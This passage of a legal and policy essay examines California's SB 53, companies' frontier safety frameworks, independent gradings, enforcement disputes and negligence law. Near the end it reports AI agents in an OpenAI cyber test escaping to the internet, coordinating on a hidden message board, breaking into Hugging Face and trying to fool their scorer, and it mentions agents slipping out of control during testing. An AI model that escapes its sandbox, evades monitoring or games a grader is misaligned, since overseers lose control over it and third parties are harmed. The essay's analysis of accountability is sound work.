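Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is more definite about consequences. The nerve-agent model would reach a "critical capability level" if its help to people with low to medium resources increased expected harm "at severe scale". Google sets an alert threshold below each such level to give early warning. If a model reaches the alert threshold but Google judges that it is still far from the critical level, Google may move the threshold. Once a model reaches the critical level, Google must write a safety case, a structured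 argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The plan also recommends a security standard for the model's weights that includes protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals.

But the plan has large exceptions. Google can use weaker security than it recommends if it judges that level adequate, for example because other companies apply the same level to similar models. When assessing the remaining risk, Google can also consider whether a competitor's model has the same ability and weaker safeguards.

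Google has some reason to consider its competitors' safeguards. If a poisoner can already get the same help from a badly protected rival model, Google's refusal protects few people. Google also argues that some safeguards do little for society unless the whole industry adopts them. But if every developer reasons this way, the least careful company sets the standard for the rest. The comparison can also go out of date, because the rival might fix its safeguards a month after Google releases a weakly protected model.

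Neither plan clearly identifies who makes the final decision. OpenAI lists seven posts and bodies that may propose changes to its plan, but does not say who accepts the remaining risk before a release. Google writes that it has "clearly defined and allocated" responsibilities, but not to whom. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, considers Google's update an improvement overall but calls the new governance section thin. Company C's page is more informative on this point, since it at least makes the chief executive responsible.

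The plans are weakest on when a company would stop development. None of the five companies seems to commit to halting at a stated point regardless of what its competitors do. A company that stopped alone might lose its lead to a less careful one, but a promise to stop only if others do doesn't protect the public until some company stops first.

### A precise promise and a vague one

OpenAI's plan contains both promises and statements of what the company may do. OpenAI promises that when it makes a material update to the plan, the changes and its reasons will be "documented in a changelog and published within 30 days of the update". On outside advice, it writes that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts in relevant domains".

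Anyone can check whether OpenAI keeps the first promise, because it specifies the triggering event, what OpenAI must publish and the deadline. If OpenAI redefined a risk tier on March 1 and had published nothing by April 1, it would have broken the promise. Its only defense would be to argue that the change was not "material".

OpenAI could keep the second promise without ever consulting an expert, because "may" only permits what the company was already free to do. The sentence also leaves open how many experts OpenAI would consult, at what stage, and whether it would publish their answers.

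SB 53 probably explains some of the difference, because OpenAI's commitments on framework changes and outside assessors are each about as precise as the law's requirements. The law gives developers 30 days to publish a materially changed framework with a justification, but it requires a developer to describe only how it "approaches" the use of outside assessors.

A company can also make a promise less precise when it revises its plan. An earlier version of Google's plan set one threshold at AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". Zhu points out that Google later replaced this with "substantially accelerating from historical rates". People could have disagreed about how to measure a doubling, but the earlier wording gave them a number and a specific baseline.

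### Independent gradings

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has graded the plans in the most detail. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, its researchers Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' plans from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria. They took the criteria from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and grouped them under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. A firm promise scored higher than a phrase like "may consider".

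The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index is broader, with 37 indicators, four of which concern safety plans. Seven experts reviewed the evidence and could weight the indicators as they saw fit. Not all graded every subject, and the institute averaged their letter grades. The table shows only the grades for safety plans, including those from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which came out shortly before SB 53 took effect.

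| Company | SaferAI score (2025) | Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C+ | C |
| Microsoft | 18% | Not graded | Not graded |
| Amazon | 18% | Not graded | Not graded |
| xAI | 16% | D+ | D |

The median company scored 18% on SaferAI's benchmark, and the lowest, the Canadian company Cohere, scored 8%. The scores are low partly because the benchmark is deliberately ambitious, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. A more useful figure is 51%, the score a company would get if it copied the best practice of any competitor on every criterion. Such a company would score 75% on governance, against a median of 20%, but only 28% on analysing risks.

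A legislature that wanted stricter minimum content on governance could copy it from plans that already exist. Seven of the twelve companies, for example, scored zero on internal audit, which other industries have used for decades. But no company has a good method for deciding how much risk is acceptable, and all twelve scored below 25% on that measure. A law that required a numerical limit would therefore depend on something the industry has not yet worked out.

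Both gradings measure what companies write, and a company can ignore a detailed plan. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 in 2025 without a model card, where developers usually report them. A watchdog group has also accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released a coding model in February 2026, though OpenAI told Fortune (2026) it was confident that it had complied. Conversely, a developer might test its models for months, write two pages about it on a lawyer's advice, and score badly. The Future of Life Institute admits that it cannot verify what companies report and has no good way to measure things like safety culture.

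SaferAI's scores also depend more on whether a commitment exists than on how good it is. Company C's pathogen threshold would earn credit for being clear even though it is absurdly high. The choice of evidence also affects the ranking. SaferAI looked only at the plans, found more explicit promises in Meta's, and scored Meta slightly above Google DeepMind. AI Lab Watch, which also considers what companies do outside their plans, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

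Both gradings rate Anthropic's and OpenAI's plans best and xAI's among the worst. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the institute based its indicators for safety plans on SaferAI's and used SaferAI's evidence. SaferAI also disclosed that it had helped write the plan of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%.

Neither grading measures compliance with SB 53. The institute gave its experts the relevant parts of the Californian, New York and Illinois laws as background but told them not to grade against them. Both gradings also mostly cover the voluntary documents. SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy instead of the compliance framework because it thought the policy was more comprehensive. The institute's experts mainly discussed version 3 of the same policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The scores are therefore weak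 evidence about the documents that California can most easily enforce. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the institute, so the percentages above describe the plans as they stood in 2025.

### Before and after SB 53 took effect

Companies have added a good deal to their plans since the plans became legally binding, but there is no clear sign that the plans have become more specific about what a company must do. The best evidence comes from Zhu, who tracked 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven companies and recorded a change when a revision altered, for example, a commitment's scope, its threshold or how firmly it bound the company. Among existing commitments that changed, companies weakened, removed or relocated 78% in revisions before SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and 72% in revisions after that date.

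Those percentages leave out new commitments, which make the later period look better. From Zhu's counts for each revision, one can compare everything that companies added or strengthened with everything they weakened, removed or relocated:

| Revisions | Added or strengthened | Weakened, removed or relocated |
|---|---|---|
| Six before January 1, 2026 | 84 | 113 |
| Six after | 166 | 117 |
| Five after, without Meta | 96 | 106 |

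Most of the improvement comes from Meta, which added 57 commitments in a single revision. Without Meta, the later revisions still removed slightly more commitments than they added, although the gap was smaller than before. All commitments are also counted equally, so dropping a promise to pause development counts the same as dropping a promise to update a list.

This is weak evidence about the law's effect. Zhu makes no causal claim, and six revisions in each group could not support one. AI models did most of the coding, and no second person checked it independently. Over the same months, companies were also preparing for European rules and competing harder. Naver, a South Korean company whose revision falls in the later group, may not be subject to SB 53. The institute's grades are also inconclusive. Between December and July, grades rose for two of the five American companies it graded,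 fell for two and stayed the same for one. Small changes like these mean little, because each grade averages a few experts' opinions and the panel gained a member in between.

Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy weakened, removed or relocated 56 commitments, the largest loss after the law took effect. The policy is voluntary and separate from the compliance framework Anthropic had published two months earlier, and some of the commitments had moved to the framework. The loss is therefore poor evidence that the binding plans have become vaguer.

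The law may instead have encouraged companies to keep their legal plans modest and put more ambitious commitments in documents the state cannot easily enforce. OpenAI describes its legal plan as "designed to meet the baseline legal requirements", which fits this explanation. But that plan covers four kinds of risk, while the voluntary Preparedness Framework tracks three, so the legal plan is not simply a reduced copy of the framework.

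## How companies are held to their own plans

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to comply with its own framework, so California's Attorney General can sue if the company's conduct differs from it. Other rules, meant to make such differences easier to discover, ban false statements, require companies to publish changes to their plans, and protect employees who report problems. Illinois will add an annual audit in 2028. No penalty under SB 53 had become public by December 2026.

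### The duty to follow the plan

A developer violates this duty when it departs from its framework, whether or not anyone is harmed. If Company C, the invented developer with the one-page plan, released a model before its chief executive had considered the risk assessment, it would break the law even if the model was harmless. The Attorney General would not have to prove carelessness, causation or damage, which are the hard parts of a negligence case.

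The state has to prove what the company did, and most of the evidence is inside the company. Enforcement is also difficult because the company decides whether a model has crossed its framework's thresholds, and so whether its own obligations apply. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, critics told Fortune (2026) that the models involved seemed to have reached "Critical", the highest level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. At that level, the framework requires OpenAI to have specified safeguards in place before it continues development. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, asked whether OpenAI disputed the designation, but the framework leaves that decision to OpenAI.

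### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 less than six weeks after the law took effect. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", according to Fortune (2026). High is the level below Critical, and under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may not release a High model until safeguards are in place. In the system card, the safety report that accompanied the model, however, OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model was High but could not rule it out, so it was treating the model as High and "activating the associated safeguards".

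The two sides disagree about which safeguards those were. Some safeguards protect against misuse by customers, and OpenAI had several of these, including automated monitoring and a programme that reserves the most advanced capabilities for trusted users. Other safeguards protect against misalignment, where the model itself deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The Midas Project, the watchdog group, said that the High rating required misalignment safeguards too, and that OpenAI did not appear to have implemented them before the release.

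OpenAI answered that this was a misreading. It said the framework requires misalignment safeguards only when a model combines high cyber capability with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. But OpenAI also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", Fortune reported, and said it had tried to clarify this in the system card.

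That concession weakens OpenAI's position. OpenAI released the clarification with the model, so nobody outside the company could have known beforehand that it read its framework this way. SB 53 obliges a developer to publish and justify material changes to its framework. The clarification was arguably a material change if it altered what the framework required, but if it only explained what the framework had always meant, OpenAI had nothing more to do. The system card also describes the model as able to take on "long-running tasks", which sounds like autonomy. But the card adds that users can steer the model while it works, and a model that completes a long task under supervision may still be unable to complete one alone.

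A court would have to decide whether to read the unclear wording against OpenAI. In contract cases, judges often read an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it, and OpenAI wrote the framework. But judges are also reluctant to penalise anyone who lacked fair warning of what a rule required. Reading the text against OpenAI seems the better choice, since otherwise a developer could avoid penalties by writing unclearly.

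No court has considered the question. The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, and by December 2026 it had announced no action over the release.

The dispute also shows a drawback of cautious classification. If OpenAI had waited for proof before rating the model High, the framework would have required less of the company, and the Midas Project would have had a much weaker complaint. A company that expects legal trouble from every precautionary rating may give fewer of them.

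OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including assessments of the danger of losing control of a model. In September, the Midas Project also accused the company of not doing so for its newest models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This accusation is easier to check than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, because anyone can look for published assessments, while only OpenAI knows which safeguards it has running.

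The Midas Project is an advocate, not a neutral judge. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, it claims to have found a consistent pattern of companies setting aside commitments that conflict with releasing a model.

### False statements

SB 53 forbids every frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. The penalty section covers only large developers, so a smaller developer that lied about catastrophic risk from its models would break the law but would not face SB 53's fine.

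The ban on false statements also covers statements outside a company's legal framework. If a company writes in a voluntary policy that it monitors all internal use of its models but monitors only half, it has made a false statement about how it manages risk, even if it has not breached its legal framework. A promise is harder to challenge, because "We will test each model for ten days" is not false when the company makes it, provided that the company means it.

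Late in the bill's passage, legislators narrowed the ban to exempt statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, according to an analysis published by the California Legislature. If a company claims that its filter stops 99% of dangerous requests, and a flaw in the test later turns out to have inflated the figure, the exemption probably applies. It would not apply if the company's own engineers had warned it about the flaw before it published the figure, because its belief would then have been unreasonable, even if the executive who signed the statement was sincere.

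The exemption does not apply to the duty to follow the framework, and this could matter in a case like GPT-5.3-Codex. If OpenAI honestly and reasonably believed its own reading of the framework, its statement about "activating the associated safeguards" would be exempt. But if a court preferred the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI's good faith would not excuse releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required.

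### Changing the plan

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. It can drop a promise at any time if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Nobody has to approve the change, and the law sets no standard for the justification, so it would probably be enough to say that competitors do not do the same and that the promise was slowing the company down.

The 30 days also start when the company makes the change. Suppose a developer that has promised ten days of testing cuts that to two on March 1, releases a model on March 4, and publishes the new framework on March 30. For most of the month, its website would have shown a promise the company had already abandoned. The Attorney General could argue that the old version stayed binding until the new one appeared, or that leaving it online was misleading. Both arguments are plausible, but the statute does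 not clearly settle the matter.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-known case of a company withdrawing a major safety commitment. The first version, from 2023, defined levels of capability and the protections each would require. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a study by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment. An appendix now covers "Commitments Related to Competitors", and whether Anthropic would delay a model depends partly on what its rivals are doing.

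Anthropic said it revised its policy mainly because of "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation across the industry, according to a statement to Business Insider that Firstpost reported. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also said that it had learned a lot about the policy's benefits and shortcomings in more than two years of using it, and that it wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The new version separates recommendations for the whole industry from Anthropic's own plans. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also provides for regular risk reports and sets rules for their external review.

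The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, and that some now consider all such commitments worthless. He thinks the common press account, that Anthropic weakened its commitments because of competition, leaves a lot out but isn't wrong.

The argument from competition is serious, but it would have applied just as well in 2023, when Anthropic made the commitment. A promise to pause places little burden on a company that has no dangerous model and no close rival. It matters only once pausing would hurt the company's business, and by then the company has good commercial reasons to withdraw it. Outsiders will learn more about the risks Anthropic takes from the added reports and reviews, but these don't replace a commitment to stop.

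SB 53 had been in force for almost eight weeks by then, but it did not prevent the change, because the policy is voluntary. Even if the commitment had been in Anthropic's legal framework, the company could have lawfully removed it by publishing the new text and its reasons, which it did anyway. Anthropic then issued three more versions of the policy by May 26, according to the list on its website.

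When a company publishes its plan, journalists and watchdogs can notice what it later withdraws and criticise the company for it. Anthropic kept the new version of its plan despite plenty of criticism.

### Employees who report problems

The state often needs insiders to report that a developer has not followed its safety plan. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from preventing a "covered employee" from reporting a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, and from punishing an employee who does. This protection covers reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague. Large developers must also run a channel for anonymous internal reports.

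An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), this is the only part of SB 53 that private individuals can enforce. Once the employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. If she wins, the court can order the company to pay her lawyers' fees.

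SB 53's whistleblower protections apply only to "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and notices that her company has cut a ten-day test to two days may not qualify. If the company's framework promised ten days, the cut breaks SB 53, and California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, should still protect her if she reports it to the state, because that law covers any employee who reports a breach of a statute. But if the framework never promised ten days, the shorter test is legal and the general law does not help her. SB 53 does protect reports of dangers that break no law, but only when they come from covered employees. A vague plan therefore reduces what most of a company's staff can safely report.

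The Legislature removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower rules in the same late amendments that narrowed the ban on false statements. An outside chemist hired to test a developer's models may know better than anyone whether the company ignored the results, but the rules do not protect her if she reports that it did. They also do not protect anyone who goes to a journalist instead of the authorities.

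### Auditors

An audit takes place whether or not anyone complains. The bill that will require annual audits in Illinois passed the state's House 110 to 0 and its Senate 52 to 5, according to the law firm Akerman, so such a requirement need not face much political opposition.

An auditor could have settled much of the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute by asking OpenAI which misalignment safeguards were running at release, which autonomy tests it had relied on, and whether anyone at the company had held its interpretation of the framework before the Midas Project complained. Outsiders had to infer the answers from a system card.

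Audits may be only a limited check on developers. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, who may hesitate to report a serious failure for fear of losing the client. Only a handful of companies will need these audits, so an auditor who offends one has few others to work for. The May text's test of substantial compliance also leaves room to excuse a broken promise as minor. An annual audit may come months after a dangerous release.

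California's AB 1405, introduced in 2025, would create a public register in which AI auditors enrol with a state agency, give people a way to report auditors' misconduct, and set rules to protect auditors' independence. A register would make it harder for a developer to hire a friendly firm with no relevant experience. But neither AB 1405 nor SB 53 requires developers to be audited, as Illinois will, so AB 1405 would be most useful alongside such a requirement.

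### The Attorney General's choice of law

Only the Attorney General can collect penalties under SB 53, so a developer can break its plan without consequence if that office has other priorities or lacks the staff to read frameworks and follow up on complaints. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that Attorney General Rob Bonta intended to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". After the Hugging Face break-in, he opened a formal investigation, and on September 30, 2026, he served OpenAI with a subpoena. His office said in the announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Department of Justice, 2026), that it was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law more broadly.

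On November 16, Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The heading of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The heading does not cite SB 53, but some of the allegations closely resemble what SB 53 prohibits. The state claims that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about its safeguards. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state also claims OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

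OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

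The older laws have several advantages for the state. SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines, whereas under the Unfair Competition Law a court can order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits. A nuisance claim concerns the danger a company creates, so OpenAI cannot answer it by showing that it never promised to contain its agents. The break-in also fell far short of SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Senator Wiener considers it a mistake that SB 53 did not cover the incident. In principle, the state could still have used SB 53 if OpenAI had departed from its framework, since doing so is a violation even if it causes no damage. But the state would have had to show exactly which commitment OpenAI broke.

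The state has also had trouble getting evidence. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and of withholding details of "the full universe of incidents". If this is accurate, the state could not establish what a developer had done even with subpoena power and a public scandal to investigate, and it would have more trouble uncovering a breach of a testing promise that drew no public attention.

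### What a violation costs

Under SB 53, the penalty for a violation depends on how serious it is, up to a cap of $1 million. Late amendments to the bill lowered the cap from $10 million. OpenAI's reported annualised revenue in 2025 was about $20 billion, or roughly $38,000 a minute. At that rate, it took in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The table applies the same rate to other penalties.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Time OpenAI needed to take in that much |
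|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 26 minutes |
| SB 53 before the late amendments | $10 million per violation | 4 hours 23 minutes |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for a later one | 26 minutes; 79 minutes |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation, for each defendant | 4 seconds |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more | 11 days |

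For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum European fine is $600 million, which is 600 times the $1 million cap in California's SB 53. The European maximum rises with revenue, and SB 1047's penalty would have risen with the cost of training, but SB 53's cap is fixed. The European Commission can impose such a fine for refusing to hand over requested documents as well as for breaking the substantive rules, which would be useful in a dispute like the one over Bonta's subpoenas.

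The size of a penalty also depends on how courts count violations. SB 53 does not define a single violation. If a developer releases one model without three promised safeguards, the state might count one violation or three, and even three would cost at most $3 million. The $2,500 penalty under the Unfair Competition Law looks trivial, but it could become much larger. If a court treated each of a million misled customers as a separate violation, the maximum for one defendant would be

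1,000,000 × $2,500 = $2.5 billion.

A court could impose less than the maximum penalty, and OpenAI would contest the count, but the possibility of the maximum gives the state far more bargaining power than SB 53 does.

An invented example shows how little SB 53's fine weighs in a decision about a release. Suppose a new model will bring in $1 billion a year, and a ten-day test that the company has promised would delay it. The delay costs

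$1 billion × 10 ÷ 365 = about $27 million

in sales. A company that thought only about money would skip the test even if it was certain to pay the full $1 million. In practice it would also think about bad publicity, nervous business customers and the risk that a later plaintiff would use the violation against it. These are probably stronger deterrents than the fine.

### The incentive to promise less

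Suppose two developers each test new models for ten days but cut the test short whenever a rival is about to launch. One promised ten days in its framework, while the other's framework mentions only "appropriate testing". Each shortened test exposes the first company to a fine, a lawsuit and bad publicity, but the second has broken no promise. A lawyer would advise the first company to rewrite its framework before the next launch, and SB 53 would let it do so.

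A company has some reasons to resist that advice. Business customers and insurers may prefer a supplier with firm commitments, and safety-minded employees may prefer to work for one. A company that withdraws a commitment must do so publicly. Developers that have signed the European code must also satisfy the AI Office, which would not accept a sentence about "appropriate testing". SB 53's penalties create none of this pressure, since they apply only to promises that a company has chosen to put in its plan and leave there.

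Raising California's penalty to the European level would not be enough. A $600 million fine would give companies a strong reason to keep their promises, but an equally strong reason to make fewer. California's current $1 million fine is probably too small to have much of either effect. The European fine is less likely to make companies promise less, because European rules also require the plans to cover certain things.

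A smaller reform would limit when a company can weaken its plan. The law could apply a weaker commitment only to models whose training begins after the company publishes the change. A developer with a finished model would then have to run the test it had promised, even if a rival was about to launch. It could still promise less for its next model, but it would have to decide that before training it, when it didn't yet know how much pressure it would face to skip the test.

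## Whether following a plan counts as reasonable care

A developer that is sued after an accident may argue that it fully complied with SB 53 by writing, publishing and following a safety plan. This would help its defence but would rarely be enough to win the case.

### Obeying the statute

American courts generally follow the rule in section 16 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute. Under that rule, compliance with a relevant statute is evidence of care, but because safety statutes usually set minimums, a jury may still find a defendant negligent for leaving out precautions that the statute did not require. For example, someone who drives at the speed limit in thick fog can still be negligent.

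The value of the evidence depends on what the statute required. If an agency has studied a danger and prescribed a precise safeguard, a jury has good reason to think that a company that installed it was careful. Compliance with SB 53 is much weaker evidence of care, because the statute leaves the level of safety to the developer. Company C, the invented developer with the one-page plan, could prove only that its chief executive had considered each model before release. If one of its models then helped someone poison a town, the jury would ask what he had considered. A developer that had promised and completed ten days of outside testing would have a far better defence, but mainly because it had done the testing rather than because it had followed its plan.

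A plan can also help the plaintiff. If a developer's framework lists nerve agents as a danger, the developer can hardly argue that a poisoning with one was unforeseeable.

### Breaking the statute

Under section 14 of the *Restatement*, a company that violates a statute without an excuse is negligent if the legislature meant the statute to prevent the kind of accident that occurred and to protect the kind of person who was harmed. Several of the ChatGPT plaintiffs rely on this rule, which is called negligence per se. California's version, in section 669 of its Evidence Code, is milder. A violation creates a presumption of negligence, which the defendant can rebut by showing that it did what a reasonable person who wanted to obey the law would have done.

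It is unclear whether victims could use violations of the frontier AI laws as proof of negligence. Only California's Attorney General can collect SB 53's penalties, and New York's RAISE Act rules out private suits over violations. A developer would argue that a victim who relies on a violation in a negligence case is getting around those limits. This argument is fairly weak in California, because the victim would be suing under the general duty of care, which SB 53 leaves in place, and would use the violation only as proof. The argument is stronger in New York because the RAISE Act expressly rules out private suits, although it also preserves rights under other law.

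The victim would face two more obstacles. SB 53 is aimed at catastrophes, so a developer could argue that a poisoning with a dozen victims was not the kind of harm the legislature had in mind. And many possible violations injure nobody, such as publishing a changed framework after 40 days instead of 30.

Private parties in California might also be able to sue under the Unfair Competition Law. Anyone who has lost money or property through an unlawful business practice can ask a court to stop the practice or order the money returned, but not to award damages. The California Supreme Court has allowed these suits even when the law the business broke gives individuals no right to sue, unless that law bars such suits. Only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53, and a court would have to decide whether that restriction also bars private parties from seeking injunctions.

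### Breaking the company's own rules

Companies often set themselves rules that no statute requires, and courts differ on how to treat a breach of those rules. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), the California Supreme Court held that a jury could consider a police department's own safety rules when deciding whether an officer had driven carelessly. An organisation that writes such a rule has presumably judged the precaution practical. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), the Indiana Supreme Court threw out a verdict for a shopper who slipped in a puddle, because the trial judge had told the jury to treat the store's manual as a sign of what the company regarded as ordinary care. A company may ask more of its staff than the law does, and the court did not want to discourage that.

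The two decisions are compatible. A jury can hear about the broken rule, but it must still decide whether the company's conduct was reasonable. Suppose a developer promises ten days of testing and stops after two. The promise suggests that the developer once thought ten days worthwhile, and its lawyers will have to explain what changed. If two days were plainly enough, the developer should still win.

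SB 53 makes following the framework a statutory duty, so a plaintiff could argue that breaking the promise violates the statute and raises the presumption of carelessness. The developer would answer that courts defer to a statute because a legislature has considered what safety requires, and no legislature has considered whether this company needed ten days. The developer seems to have the better argument, because otherwise a company that promised ten days would face a presumption that Company C could avoid by promising nothing. A court could still let the jury hear about the promise.

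### Safe harbours

Some legislators have proposed protecting companies from liability if they meet a stated condition. California's SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, began as one such proposal. Under the early version, the Attorney General would have approved private bodies to certify AI systems. According to the law firm Pillsbury, certification would have given developers an affirmative defence against certain civil claims. An affirmative defence defeats a claim even if the plaintiff's allegations are true.

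The bill no longer included that protection when Governor Newsom signed it on September 9, 2026. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. SB 1047 had used almost the same words for its four considerations. The state's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028, to write the criteria for designating expert auditors, called independent verification organizations. These auditors may charge market rates, but their fee may not depend on the result. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the framework as voluntary, and the bill does not require any developer to hire an auditor.

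The clause on lawsuits applies if an audit took place, whether or not the company passed it. A plaintiff could therefore use a critical audit, just as a developer could use a favourable one. Courts would probably have admitted both without the clause. The new law gives companies that expect good results a modest reason to commission an audit, but those that expect bad results can go without one.

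Senator Cynthia Lummis's Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act, or RISE Act, introduced in Congress in June 2025, would give developers immunity in a narrow class of cases: errors by AI tools that professionals such as doctors and lawyers use to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a model card and the specification that governs the model's behaviour, and tell professionals about the tool's limits. It would lose the immunity if it had acted recklessly or committed fraud. A patient whose doctor relied on a faulty AI diagnosis might then be able to sue only the doctor. The bill would not protect a developer whose customer made a nerve agent with its model, because no professional was serving a client.

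The best argument for safe harbours is that they give developers certainty. A developer cannot measure the probabilities in Hand's formula, so it cannot know whether a jury will think it tested enough. A certificate would give it an answer in advance. A safe harbour would also reward ambitious commitments, which SB 53 tends to discourage. If a company earned protection from lawsuits by promising and completing ten days of testing, its lawyers would have a reason to recommend the promise.

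Some evidence from nuclear power suggests that good records already help operators without a formal safe harbour. Kierans and colleagues cite research in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that thoroughly documenting how an operator manages risk can significantly reduce its exposure to liability and make insurance easier to obtain. This supports asking companies for better records but weakens the case for giving them immunity in return.

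The objection is that a company could avoid liability by completing paperwork. In the earlier invented example, a $20 million test reduced the expected loss by $50 million, so a developer that skipped it was negligent. If a certifier requires only a $2 million test and certification is a complete defence, the developer can run the cheaper test, skip the better one, and owe the victims nothing if disaster follows. If several certifiers compete for its business, the developer also has a reason to choose the most lenient. Even a good standard can become outdated and still protect companies from claims over dangers that its drafters never considered.

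Whether following a plan should count as reasonable care depends on the quality of the standard the plan must meet, and California does not yet have a standard. The legislature was therefore right to drop the protection from SB 813. If demanding standards emerge, it could offer a smaller protection, such as exempting companies that pass an audit from punitive damages. Victims would still receive compensation.

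### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do without them. One of the two models was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, responsible for most of the activity, was an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

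In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI gives these dates:

- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to.
- **June 27:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run did not have to stop.
- **July 5:** After an outage, staff found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline and made fixes.
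- **July 7:** Cyber evaluations resumed.
- **July 8:** Agents reached the public internet.
- **July 11 to 13:** Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems.
- **July 20:** OpenAI found evidence connecting its agents to the break-in, which Hugging Face had disclosed on July 16.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). At OpenAI's request, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research examined the period from July 7 to 13. They identified about 1,200 agents that had used the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

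OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to the test. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. The difference matters to researchers trying to prevent a repeat, but much less to a negligence claim, which concerns whether the people in charge were careless.

### Was OpenAI careless?

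No court has decided whether OpenAI was negligent, so the analysis below is of a hypothetical suit by Hugging Face under California law. It relies largely on facts that OpenAI itself reported.

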